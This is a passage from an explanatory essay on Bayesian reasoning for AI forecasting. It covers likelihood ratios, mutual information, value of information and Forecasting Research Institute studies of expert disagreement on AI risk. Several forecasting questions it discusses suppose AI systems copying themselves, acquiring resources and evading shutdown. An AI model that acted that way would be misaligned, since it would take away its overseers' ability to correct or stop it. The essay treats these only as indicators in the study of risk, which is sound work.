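A demanding threshold makes "yes" strong evidence and "no" weak evidence, and an easy threshold does the reverse. An early deadline works like a demanding threshold. A late deadline can make "no" almost decisive, but by the end of 2028 people can see directly whether F has come true. The best choice also depends on how probable each answer is, since a strong reading that almost never occurs is of little use.

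If the lab publishes the actual share, scoring the share is better than scoring a yes or no. In these figures, a share between 50% and 90% has a likelihood of 0.4 under F and 0.18 under G, so its ratio is 2.2. A share above 90% has a ratio of 15. The yes-or-no version gives both results the same ratio of 3.5.

Forecasters need to fix the threshold in advance. Otherwise, if the share is 30%, an optimist can say the lab has passed 25% and a sceptic can say it has missed 50%.

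### Newman's signs of a fast path to AGI

In January 2025 the software entrepreneur Steve Newman described a slow and a fast path to AGI, which he defined as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. On the slow path, AI has had no earth-shaking impact by 2035. Even on the fast path, Newman found it hard to imagine AGI before the end of 2028. He listed signs that would show which path we are on. On the fast path, he expected major progress on many of them in 2025 and on almost all of them in 2026.

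His descriptions of the two paths make it possible to sort the signs:

| Sign | Fast path | Slow path |
|---|---|---|
| Better scores on hard mathematics and AI research benchmarks | Yes | Yes |
| Data centre spending keeps growing geometrically | Yes | Perhaps not: budgets may level off |
| A larger model brings a broad leap | Yes, preferably by the end of 2025 | Larger models, but smaller gains |
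| Use spreads beyond early adopters | Yes | Slowly and unevenly |
| Agents work for hours on open-ended tasks and resist trickery | Yes, widely by 2026 | Mostly poor results, even past 2030 |
| Reasoning improves on tasks without clear right answers | Yes | Little |
| Major breakthroughs, such as continuous learning | At least one a year | One every few years |

Newman thought the most important sign was how much AI is accelerating AI research, but doubted that outsiders could see it. For progress in reasoning, he wrote down what would count as evidence for the slow path as well as the fast one. For most of the other signs, he gave only the encouraging reading.

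Newman's slow path includes increasingly impressive results on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Better scores alone therefore cannot distinguish it from the fast path, but the speed of improvement might. Newman counted clearly superhuman scores by the end of 2025 as support for the fast path. Wiblin reports that an index combining about 40 benchmarks has risen two to three times faster since September 2024 than before, and AI also produced new mathematics in 2026.

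The sign of continued growth in spending has clearly appeared. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion for the full year. But Newman wrote only that investment *may* slow down on the slow path. If continued growth had a probability of 0.95 on the fast path and 0.5 on the slow one, seeing it provides 2.8 decibans of evidence for the fast path. A pullback would have provided 10 decibans for the slow path.

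Wiblin describes Anthropic's Mythos as perhaps five times the size of its predecessor, and says it delivered roughly six months of progress in three. It came in 2026, after Newman's preferred date. A larger model is also weaker evidence than its place on the list suggests, because Newman's fast path relies mainly on better data and training methods, with models that stay the same size or shrink.

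On the slow path, problems that take people more than a few hours remain especially difficult for AI. According to Wiblin, by July 2026 the best models often completed software tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours. He dates the change to late 2025, when tens of thousands of programmers found they could leave significant projects to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Millions of people have since started using agents, so if agents can still be tricked, that has not prevented widespread adoption.

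Results on messier work were much worse. Wiblin cites a test that simulates a month of work in fields such as product management, where the best model fully completed a task only about 3% of the time. An AI that managed a café in Stockholm ran its bank balance down from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. It also ordered 120 eggs for a café that had no way to cook them. By mid-2026, then, agents could do long software tasks but could not run a small business well. Newman's wording covers both kinds of work, so each camp could count the sign as evidence for its own view.

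Wiblin could see no progress on continuous learning, which would let a model keep learning from experience as people do. The lack of a breakthrough there favours the slow path. He attributes the improvement in agents to more computing power, more data and more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that worked.

Newman had expected useful agents to require new breakthroughs on either path. Useful agents without a breakthrough were therefore improbable on both, and they favour the fast path only to the extent that they were less improbable on that path than on the other. They also suggest that AI could develop in a way that neither path described, which a likelihood ratio between the two cannot show.

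## How can an indicator be valued before it is read?

Forecasters cannot follow every possible indicator closely, so they have to choose which ones to watch before knowing the results. Each likelihood ratio applies to only one possible reading of an indicator. The code-change indicator has a ratio of 3.5 if the answer is yes and 0.375 if it is no. To compare it with other indicators, a forecaster needs a single figure that averages over both answers.

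One such figure is the expected weight of evidence, which for this indicator is 2.5 decibans in favour of F if F is true and 2.3 in favour of G if G is true. A forecaster who gives F a probability of one third expects about 2.4 decibans in favour of whichever scenario is true. Someone already 99.9% sure of G would also expect 2.3 decibans, though that evidence would be of little use to them. Expected weight measures how well the indicator separates the scenarios, but does not account for how much the forecaster still has to learn.

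### Mutual information

The usual measure of what a forecaster has left to learn is entropy. For a scenario with probability p and a single rival, it is

entropy = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

The unit is the bit. A probability of 50% has an entropy of 1 bit, the uncertainty of a coin toss, and a probability of 0 or 1 has an entropy of zero. The mutual information between an indicator and the scenarios is the amount by which a forecaster expects entropy to fall on learning the reading. Here are the figures for the code-change indicator:

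| | Chance of this reading | Probability of F | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reading | | 33% | 0.918 bits |
| Positive reading | 37% | 64% | 0.946 bits |
| Negative reading | 63% | 16% | 0.629 bits |

The average entropy after reading the indicator is 0.367 × 0.946 + 0.633 × 0.629 = 0.745 bits. The mutual information is 0.918 − 0.745, or about 0.17 bits, which is 19% of the initial entropy.

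A positive reading is still worth knowing, even though it leaves this forecaster slightly less certain than before by replacing a mild confidence in G with an even milder confidence in F. Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty across possible readings. That average can't be negative, but a single reading can easily increase uncertainty.

### Alarms that almost never go off

Mutual information makes it possible to rank indicators from the previous section, for a forecaster who gives F one third:

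| Indicator, by the end of 2027 | Chance of "yes" | Ratio for "yes" | Mutual information | Share of initial uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 25% of code changes need no steering | 70% | 1.5 | 0.08 bits | 8% |
| Over 50% need no steering | 37% | 3.5 | 0.17 bits | 19% |
| Over 90% need no steering | 11% | 15 | 0.12 bits | 13% |
| Mass dismissal of researchers | 0.7% | 20 | 0.008 bits | 0.8% |
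| New benchmark record | 96% | 1.02 | 0.002 bits | 0.2% |

The mass dismissal has the highest likelihood ratio in the table, but the forecaster gives it less than a 1% chance of happening. If the lab keeps its staff, the forecaster learns almost nothing. The code-change indicator is worth about 22 times as much as the mass-dismissal indicator.

Making the alarm more decisive hardly helps. Even if a mass dismissal were impossible under G, so that seeing one proved F, the indicator would still remove only 1.2% of the uncertainty on average, because a mass dismissal has only a 2% probability under F.

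Of the three thresholds for code changes, 50% is the most informative, although a "yes" at 90% is much stronger evidence. If the lab instead publishes which of four bands the share falls in (up to 25%, 25–50%, 50–90% or above 90%), the mutual information rises to 0.21 bits, or 23% of the initial uncertainty.

### Value of information

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more useful to policymakers, has applied this idea to questions about AI. Some of its researchers had already argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

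The institute's measure of a question's worth is its value of information. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, define it as the average distance that the answer would move a forecaster's belief. With R for "yes", F for the outcome in question and G for its absence, the formula is

value of information = P(R) × D(R) + P(not R) × D(not R)

D(R) = P(F | R) × log[P(F | R) / P(F)] + P(G | R) × log[P(G | R) / P(G)]

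D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. For the code-change indicator, D is 0.276 bits after a positive reading and 0.114 bits after a negative one. The average of D always equals the mutual information, which here is 0.173 bits. The institute's published figures correspond to base-10 logarithms, so its unit is in effect Turing's ban.

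Someone who is nearly certain has little uncertainty to remove, so even a perfect question would have a low value for them. To compare people with different priors, the institute divides by the most that any question could achieve, which is the entropy of the forecaster's initial belief:

percentage of maximum = value of information / entropy of P(F)

The 19% above is a percentage of maximum. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues give the example of Alice, who thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If AI does that by 2030, she would raise her estimate of the risk of catastrophe to 28%, and if not, she would lower it to 15.7%. The 2030 question is therefore worth 0.0045 bans to her out of a possible 0.217, or about 2.1% of the maximum, which would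 put it among the better questions in their study.

The percentage only partly removes the effect of the prior. With the same likelihoods of 0.7 and 0.2, the code-change indicator scores 19% for a forecaster who gives F a probability of one third, 10% for one who gives it 1%, and 7% for one who gives it 0.1%. So a low score from a sceptic doesn't necessarily mean the sceptic thinks the evidence is weak.

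Economists usually use "value of information" differently, to mean how much better off a decision-maker expects to be for having the information. The regulator from earlier can prepare for F at a cost of 1 unit. If being caught unprepared would cost 10 units, the code-change indicator has no value in this sense, because no reading would change the regulator's decision. If it would cost 2 units, waiting for the indicator reduces the expected cost from 0.67 to 0.57. The institute's measure gives the indicator the same value in both cases, because it ranks questions by how much one can expect to learn from the answers. Anyone who wants to act on the answers needs to check separately that a decision depends on them.

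### From conditional forecasts to likelihood ratios

A conditional forecast is a probability that assumes some event happens, like Alice's 28%. People often find it more natural to give one than to judge how probable a reading would be under each scenario. Either will do, because rearranging Bayes' rule gives

likelihood ratio = posterior odds / prior odds

Alice's prior odds are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25, and her odds after a "yes" would be 0.28/0.72 = 0.39. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.6, or 1.9 decibans. A medical test with this ratio would be very poor by the standards of the clinical guide quoted earlier, even though this is one of the better questions about AI risk.

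Rosenberg and colleagues describe two further forecasters, to show what a participant's single best question typically looked like. They give only the probabilities, but the ratios follow from them:

| | Before | After "yes" | Ratio for "yes" | After "no" | Ratio for "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried forecaster | 25% | 6.2% | 0.20 | 29.7% | 1.27 |
| Sceptical forecaster | 1% | 3.37% | 3.5 | 0.41% | 0.41 |

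Both forecasters give "yes" a 20% chance. The worried forecaster would treat it as evidence against catastrophe, with a likelihood ratio of about 1/5 (7 decibans), while the sceptic would treat it as 5.4 decibans of evidence for catastrophe.

That last number also makes it possible to recover the likelihoods themselves. For the sceptic,

P(R | F) = P(F | R) × P(R) / P(F) = 0.0337 × 0.2 / 0.01 = 0.67

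The same calculation for G gives 0.20. These are almost exactly the likelihoods of the code-change indicator.

The formula can also be used to identify impossible answers. If someone gives catastrophe a 1% probability and "yes" 20%, their forecast of catastrophe conditional on "yes" can't exceed 5%, because a higher figure would make P(R | F) greater than 1. McCaslin and colleagues found that forecasters often struggled to keep within this limit, and asked survey respondents to revise answers that broke it. They didn't need to ask for the probability of catastrophe after a "no", because conservation of expected evidence determines it from the other three numbers.

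The ratios compare catastrophe with all other scenarios, which each forecaster may weight differently. The institute also often reports relative risk, which divides the probabilities instead of the odds. The two measures are nearly equal when the probabilities are tiny, but a rise from 17% to 32% is a relative risk of 1.9 and a likelihood ratio of 2.3.

A conditional forecast is also a judgement about evidence, which may differ from a judgement about causes. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that AI regulation might reduce the risk and still be a bad sign, if governments would pass it only after something alarming had happened. They believe most participants took into account everything that a "yes" would suggest about the world. A likelihood ratio requires answers of this kind, but such answers don't show whether regulation would help.

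### Asking experts for better questions

Between May 2022 and October 2023, the institute tried to produce questions with a high value of information on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Its researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewer asked for events, usually at three successive dates, that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change the person's estimate of the risk. The institute offered a $1,000 prize to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

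A team of writers turned the suggestions into 75 questions with precise conditions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each. The researchers then chose a smaller set and asked the superforecasters to spend about 20 minutes on each question. For comparison, the same group rated ten of the most popular AI questions on the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets.

Nine of the 13 questions in the comparison that came from expert interviews scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the expert-derived ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). Among questions that resolve later, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could be chance because there were so few forecasters (p = .10).

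| Question | Source | Percentage of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050, and the response does little to prevent a repeat | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI shuts many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs by 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
| OpenAI announces that it has solved the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence | Platforms | 0.28% |
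| AI passes a demanding version of the Turing test before 2030 | Platforms | 0.27% |
| AI makes over $1 million of purchases a year by itself by 2030 | Interviews | 0.02% |

The score of 3.55% is an average across eight forecasters, and one of them accounts for most of it. This forecaster gave the event a 0.5% chance of happening, but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it did. That is a likelihood ratio of about 111, and the question scored 25% of this forecaster's maximum. The other seven average about 0.5%. Without this answer, the expert-derived questions for 2030 would be roughly six times as informative as the popular ones, rather than nine times. The top score of 6.34% also depends heavily on one person.

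The outlier's numbers are coherent. They imply that the event would come first in half of the cases where AI causes extinction. An event with a 0.5% chance can be very informative about an outcome with a 0.1% chance if it would often precede that outcome. The mass dismissal of researchers was nearly worthless as an indicator because F would usually come true without it.

Thelean towards the interviews also comes from how the questions were selected. The researchers chose most of the expert-derived questions for their promise, partly using one-minute forecasts by the same eight superforecasters. They chose the platform questions for popularity, and people on those platforms pick questions for many reasons besides how informative they are. So the study is reasonable evidence that searching for informative questions and then filtering them works better than taking popular ones, but it can't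 show how much of the improvement came from talking to experts.

The study is weaker evidence about which particular questions matter. Neither the superforecasters' nor the experts' ratings showed a statistically significant difference between any two questions. The estimates were also unstable. The superforecasters' average probability of extinction rose from 0.25% in July 2023 to 0.94% in a follow-up the next year, mainly because two people had raised theirs about fourfold. McCaslin and colleagues add that almost nothing is known about how accurate conditional forecasts are, especially over decades. Value of information measures how much people expect to learn, and that expectation could be wrong.

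Eleven experts, most of them worried about AI, rated small random selections of the questions. Their highest-scoring question was whether the world will still lack an aligned AGI in 2070. It scored 14.7% of the maximum for them and 0.4% for the superforecasters. On average, a "yes" would raise the experts' estimate of the risk by half and lower the superforecasters' by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took a "yes" to mean there would probably be no AGI at all.

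### Would the answer bring two people closer?

The answer to a question can inform two people and still leave them disagreeing as much as before, or more. The institute therefore has a second measure, the value of discrimination, which is how much two people's disagreement should shrink once they know the answer.

It first measures the disagreement by asking what each person would gain in accuracy by adopting the other's probability, if the other is right. When a and b are the two probabilities, the gains add up to

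disagreement = (a − b) × (log-odds of a − log-odds of b)

The value of discrimination is how much people disagree about the risk now minus how much they would disagree, on average, after learning the answer. They usually also disagree about the chance of a "yes", so the average weights the answers using a compromise, the geometric mean of their odds.

The sceptic and the optimist about automation give F probabilities of 10% and 80%. Because they accept the same likelihoods, the code-change indicator doesn't change the gap between their log-odds. The gap between their probabilities does narrow, from 70 percentage points to 65 after a positive reading or 56 after a negative one. The sceptic gives a positive reading a 25% chance and the optimist gives it 60%. Using the compromise figure of 41%, the indicator reduces the percentage-point gap by about 14% on average.

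If two people don't accept the same likelihoods, the value of discrimination can be negative. This could happen with the question about aligned AGI, because a "yes" would worry the people who are already worried and reassure the people who are not.

### Eight weeks of argument

In a 2022 tournament, specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run, and that neither group materially changed the other's views.

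The institute followed this up in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They read background material, debated online and in video calls, and looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and change their minds about the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the median concerned participant spent 31.

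The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Some of this change had nothing to do with the debate, as three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts cited the response of governments and the public to AI that spring. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the remaining gap.

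The best shared question was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap within the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

The group medians show why the effect is so small. A "yes" would raise the median sceptic's forecast from 0.1% to 1%, a likelihood ratio of about 10. That is strong evidence, but it closes less than one percentage point of the gap. Moving someone from 0.12% to 20% would take a ratio of about 200. A "no" would lower the median concerned forecast only to about 23%.

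The most informative 2030 question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. This makes sense if those people are good judges of evidence, since their opinions in 2030 will reflect what they have learned by then. But these questions don't identify what evidence to look for, and nobody will change their mind if everyone waits for their peers to do so first.

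### Why 2030 settles so little about 2100

Suppose two people agree about what each answer to a question would mean. Then any gap between their forecasts for 2100 must come from a gap between their forecasts for the question:

gap about 2100 = gap about the question × difference the answer makes

The two possible answers to a question can lead to forecasts at most 100 percentage points apart, so if a question fully settles a 20-point disagreement about 2100, people must already disagree about its answer by at least 20 points. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters who put the probability of catastrophe at 1% and 40%. Both think catastrophe is very likely if AI transforms economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise, so learning whether it does would remove over 99% of their disagreement. But the two forecasters already put the probability of that growth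 at 1% and 44%, so their disagreement about catastrophe comes mostly from their disagreement about 2030.

The participants in the study were mostly not like this. On half of the 36 questions about 2030, the medians of the two groups were within ten percentage points of each other. On others they were far apart, but the answers often made little difference to either side:

| By 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Percentage of maximum: concerned | Percentage of maximum: sceptics |
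|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US requires tests before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Four peer-reviewed cases of AI seeking things useful for almost any goal, such as resources | 65% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| US growth has averaged at least 4% a year since 2023 | 25% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| METR's "yes" on copying, resources and shutdown | 25% | 1% | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| A theoretical solution to alignment that careful experts accept | 5% | 5% | 1.51% | 0.01% |

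(All figures are group medians.)

The groups disagreed by 70 points about compulsory testing, but the median member of each would not have changed their estimate of the risk. They agreed about the chance that alignment would be solved. A solution would have cut the concerned group's median risk estimate from 25% to 2% and left the sceptics' unchanged. Poor wording may explain some of the cases where estimates would not have changed. Both groups thought it mattered whether AI would seek power and resources, but several participants thought published examples were too easy to produce, or too hard to judge, to mean much.

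Both groups expected AI to become very capable. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would follow and how soon. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. For a broader set of terrible outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, the concerned group's median probability was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. Both accounts roughly predict rapid progress in the 2020s, so such progress has a likelihood ratio close to 1 between them.

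*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Forecasting Research Institute, Jhrosenberg and colleagues, 2024) argues that when people disagree a lot, probably no single question would greatly reduce the disagreement, because if one existed they would already disagree less. The imaginary pair shows that this isn't logically necessary, but it seems right for people who have spent weeks looking for such a question. Several answers together might do more. The collaboration didn't ask about combinations, but the conditional trees study did, for four of its highest-scoring questions. If all four had the alarming answer, the superforecasters' average estimate of extinction risk would rise from 0.94% to about 10%. That is a large increase, but still below the 17% that the experts in the study already estimated, and two of the four questions run until 2050.

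For the experts in that study, the later questions were much more informative. Questions for 2050 to 2070 averaged 5.9% of the maximum, compared with 0.6% for those resolving by 2030 (p = .043). Similarly, the most informative question for the concerned group in the collaboration was whether economic growth would exceed 15% in any year before 2070. It scored 8.9%, compared with 2.4% for their best 2030 question. But if AI displaces humans as early as 2045, as the median member of that group expected, an answer in 2070 would come 25 years too late to serve as a warning.

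## What is the likelihood of a reading under a loosely described scenario?

So far the code-change indicator has had one likelihood under each scenario, 0.7 under F and 0.2 under G. But AI could come to do nearly all AI research by the end of 2028 in many ways, and a given reading may be more likely under some than others. A phrase such as "fast progress" covers even more possibilities. To estimate the likelihood, a forecaster needs to divide the scenario into versions specific enough to imagine in detail.

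Here is one way to divide F and G, again with invented numbers:

| Scenario | Version | Weight | Likelihood of a positive reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | Coding first: AI masters coding in 2027 and the rest of research in 2028 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| F | Late surge: most of the progress comes in 2028 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| F | Cautious labs: AI could work alone in 2027, but people keep steering it | 0.2 | 0.3 |
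| G | Easy code: AI makes routine changes alone, but people design the experiments | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| G | Hard code: AI still loses its way in large programs | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The weight is the probability of the version if the scenario is true, so the weights within each scenario add up to 1. The scenario's likelihood is the weighted average over its versions:

P(R | F) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.66

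P(R | G) = 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.19

The likelihood ratio is 0.66 / 0.19, or about 3.5. When a scenario has several versions, statisticians usually call this ratio a Bayes factor. Counting futures shows why the average is correct. Of 100 futures of type F, 50 are coding-first, and 45 of those have a positive reading. Another 15 late-surge futures and 6 cautious-labs futures also have a positive reading, which makes 66 of the 100.

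Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, give the same formula for a trial. A juror lists every course of events that would justify a guilty vote and every one that would not, then takes a weighted average of the likelihood of the evidence over each list. They point out that the resulting ratio generally depends on prior probabilities. It leaves out how probable F is compared with G, but the weights within each average are themselves prior probabilities, and people can disagree about them.

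That disagreement can change which scenario the reading supports. Suppose two forecasters accept all five likelihoods in the table. One is sure that F would come about through cautious labs and that G would mean easy code, so the ratio is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75, which is weak evidence for G. The other is sure that F would come about through coding first and that G would mean hard code, so the ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, which is fairly strong evidence for F.

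The relative weights of two versions of a scenario matter only if the reading is more likely under one than the other. If F is equally likely to produce a positive reading whether an American or a Chinese lab leads, there is no need to separate those two versions.

The weights also change with each reading. After a positive reading, the weight of coding first rises from 0.5 to 0.45 / 0.66, or 0.68, and the weight of easy code rises from 0.3 to 0.63. Suppose a second lab then reports a positive reading with the same likelihoods, and the two readings are independent within each version. The likelihood ratio for the second reading is only 2.6, because the first made easy code the more probable version of G. Good credits the statistician Herman Rubin with reminding him that weights of evidence can usually be simply added only when each hypothesis has a single version.

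### The price of flexibility

Some scenarios seem to fit any reading. Suppose a commentator predicts only that AI will "transform research". This has a version to suit each of the four bands in which the share of code changes without steering could fall. If each version is certain of its own band and the four are equally probable, the scenario gives every band a likelihood of 0.25. A bolder rival gives most of its probability to one band:

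| Share needing no steering | Vague scenario | Bold scenario | Ratio, bold to vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 25% | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 25–50% | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 50–90% | 0.25 | 0.85 | 3.4 |
| Above 90% | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.2 |

The likelihoods of all the possible readings add up to 1, so a scenario that leaves room for every band can't make them all highly likely. This is true even though the commentator can describe any share as consistent with the prediction. A share between 50% and 90% favors the bold scenario by a factor of 3.4. Any other share favors the vague scenario by a factor of 5, which is appropriate because the bold scenario's confident prediction failed.

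In *Understanding Bayesianism*, a reply to critics of numerical methods in case research, Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021) describe a related "Occam penalty", named after the principle that simpler explanations are preferable. They place it in the prior odds, so a complicated explanation starts with low odds and has to fit the evidence well enough to make up for them.

The two penalties can be equivalent. A forecaster who gives F a probability of one third and half of that to coding first should give coding first a probability of one sixth. Its prior odds relative to G are then 0.25, and a positive reading multiplies them by 0.9 / 0.19 to give 1.18. Adding the odds for the late surge (0.39) and the cautious labs (0.16) gives odds of 1.74 for F as a whole, the same as using the averaged likelihood. So the forecaster can use the high likelihood of a single version, but only with that version's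 own low prior. A forecaster who has already averaged over the versions should not also lower F's prior for having so many.

### Versions chosen after the reading

The most common way to escape the penalty is to choose the version after seeing the reading. After a positive reading, an optimist might say that F had always meant coding first. That raises the likelihood of the reading under F from 0.66 to 0.9 and the ratio from 3.5 to 4.7. If the optimist keeps the original prior of one third for F, its posterior probability is 70% instead of 63%.

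After a negative reading, the same optimist might say that F had always meant cautious labs. A negative reading has a likelihood of 0.7 under that version and 0.81 under G, so the ratio is 0.86 and the optimist barely needs to update. Averaging over the versions of F would have given a ratio of 0.34 / 0.81, or 0.42. The optimist's mistake is to assign, under F, a likelihood of 0.9 to a positive reading and 0.7 to a negative one. These add up to 1.6, but the two readings can't both occur, so their likelihoods under F can't total more than 1.

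The blog post *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014) discusses an example of this problem from the statistician Richard Royall. Someone shuffles an ordinary-looking pack of cards and turns over the ace of diamonds. This card was certain to turn up if all 52 cards were aces of diamonds, but had a probability of 1/52 in a normal pack. The likelihood ratio in favour of the strange pack is therefore 52, or 17 decibans. Yet any other card would have given equally strong support to a pack made up only of that card.

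Averaging over versions resolves the puzzle. "The pack consists of 52 identical cards" has 52 versions, one for each card. If they are equally probable, the likelihood of drawing the ace of diamonds is 1/52, the same as for a normal pack. The ratio is therefore 1, and drawing one card provides no evidence that somebody has tampered with the pack. The ratio of 52 is correct only for a pack made entirely of aces of diamonds, which is one of 52 possible trick packs and should have a correspondingly small prior.

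Forecasters can protect themselves by writing down the versions, weights and likelihoods before the reading arrives. They can still use good ideas that come later. In *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, a guide for political scientists who weigh rival explanations of a single event, Fairfield and Charman (2017) advise anyone who thinks of a new hypothesis to start again and reassign the priors, giving the new hypothesis the probability it would have deserved before the evidence came in.

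Suppose that after a positive reading, a sceptic realises that a lab might stop checking most code changes to save money and count the unchecked ones as needing no steering. This is a new version of G, under which the reading has a likelihood of perhaps 0.8. If the sceptic treats it as what G meant all along, the ratio is 0.66 / 0.8 and the reading slightly favours G. But the new version should get only the weight it would have deserved before the reading. If that is 5% of G's weight, G's likelihood rises from 0.19 to 0.22 and the ratio falls from 3.5 to 3.0, so the reading still counts against G.

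### Why "not F" is hard to score

Comparing F with "not F" covers every alternative without listing any, but it is hard to work out what "not F" predicts. Titelbaum (2024) gives the example of general relativity. If the theory is false, it isn't clear what physicists should expect an experiment to show. Sober (2012) likewise argues in *Elliott Sober Responds on Foundations of Simplicity* that we may be able to work out how probable a set of observations is from general relativity, but not from its negation.

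Fairfield and Charman recommend comparing a hypothesis with concrete rivals. In their example, police investigating a murder find suspect A's glove at the scene. The probability of this if A is innocent depends on who else could have done it. If the only plausible alternative is that A's bitter ex-spouse killed the victim and framed A, it could be fairly probable, since the ex-spouse might still have had access to A's belongings. If the only plausible alternative is that a complete stranger was the killer, it could be very improbable.

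To see how much this matters, suppose the glove had a probability of 0.2 if A is guilty, 0.4 if the ex-spouse is, and 0.001 if a stranger is. (Fairfield and Charman don't give numbers.) The glove favours A over the stranger by a factor of 200, and the ex-spouse over A by a factor of 2. The ratio of "A did it" to "A didn't do it" depends on how probable the ex-spouse is, assuming that A is innocent:

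| Probability of the ex-spouse if A is innocent | Likelihood of the glove if A is innocent | Ratio for A's guilt |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 | 40 |
| 10% | 0.041 | 4.9 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 1.0 |

When a detective reports only that the glove is five times as probable if A is guilty, the figure depends on an unstated judgement about the ex-spouse. Giving a separate ratio for each rival is clearer, as with the stall scenario earlier.

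A rival also has to be specific enough for someone to estimate how likely a reading would be if it were true. Bennett and colleagues consider the claim that greed and grievance "both matter" as causes of rebellion too vague to have a likelihood. Their replacements include the hypothesis that people rebel only when greedy leaders exploit widespread grievances, and the hypothesis that greed and grievance each add to the pressure independently until enough people pass a threshold. Someone can imagine a country in which either of these is true and ask what a historian would find there. "AI is speeding up AI research" is also too vague, since supporters of both F and G could agree with it.

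The essay *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* applies this standard to complaints that Eliezer Yudkowsky and others have failed to update on the behaviour of language models. It argues that nobody can say how much they should have updated without knowing each view well enough to "mentally inhabit" a world where it is true and work out what else would happen there. This is probably harder than describing an opponent's view in terms its supporters would accept, and even the people who proposed the main views often can't do it. The two camps in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration could summarise each other's arguments, but they may not have been able to say how probable a given reading would be if the other side were right.

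### Possibilities nobody listed

Replacing "not F" with named rivals leaves out any possibility nobody thought to name. In effect, the forecaster gives those possibilities a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. Lund and Iyer suspect that people usually do this by accident or for convenience, since few would insist that an unlisted possibility could never be true.

The ratio still correctly compares F and G. But if a reading was improbable under both, it may be much better evidence for something else. In 2026 people had useful AI agents without the new breakthroughs that Newman had expected on both his fast and slow paths. Suppose this had a probability of 0.1 on the fast path and 0.02 on the slow one. If the two paths were equally probable beforehand, the ratio of 5 would raise the fast path to 83%. Now add a third path, on which more computing power and training are enough to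 produce useful agents, and give the reading a probability of 0.8 on it. Even if this path starts at only 10%, with 45% for each of the others, it ends up at 60%, and the fast path falls to 34%.

The blog post *The “catch-all” factor* (2015) reprints an exchange in which the statistician George Barnard objected that nobody can ever list every hypothesis. L. J. Savage replied that a "something else" hypothesis can complete the list, and that this is quite workable as long as one can honestly regard it as rather improbable. It's possible to work out why that condition matters. Nobody knows the likelihood of a reading under "something else", but it must be between 0 and 1. If q is the prior probability of "something else", then after a reading R its probability can be at most

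q / (q + (1 − q) × P(R | one of the listed scenarios is true))

If F has one third of the probability not given to "something else" and G has two thirds, a positive reading has a probability of about 0.35 under the listed scenarios. If q is 5%, the probability of "something else" can't rise above 13% after a positive reading, and the probability of F must be between 55% and 63%. If q is 40%, "something else" could rise to 66%, and F could be anywhere from 22% to 63%. A forecaster who seriously doubts that the list is complete should therefore try to name more scenarios before drawing conclusions about F.

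### One number or a range?

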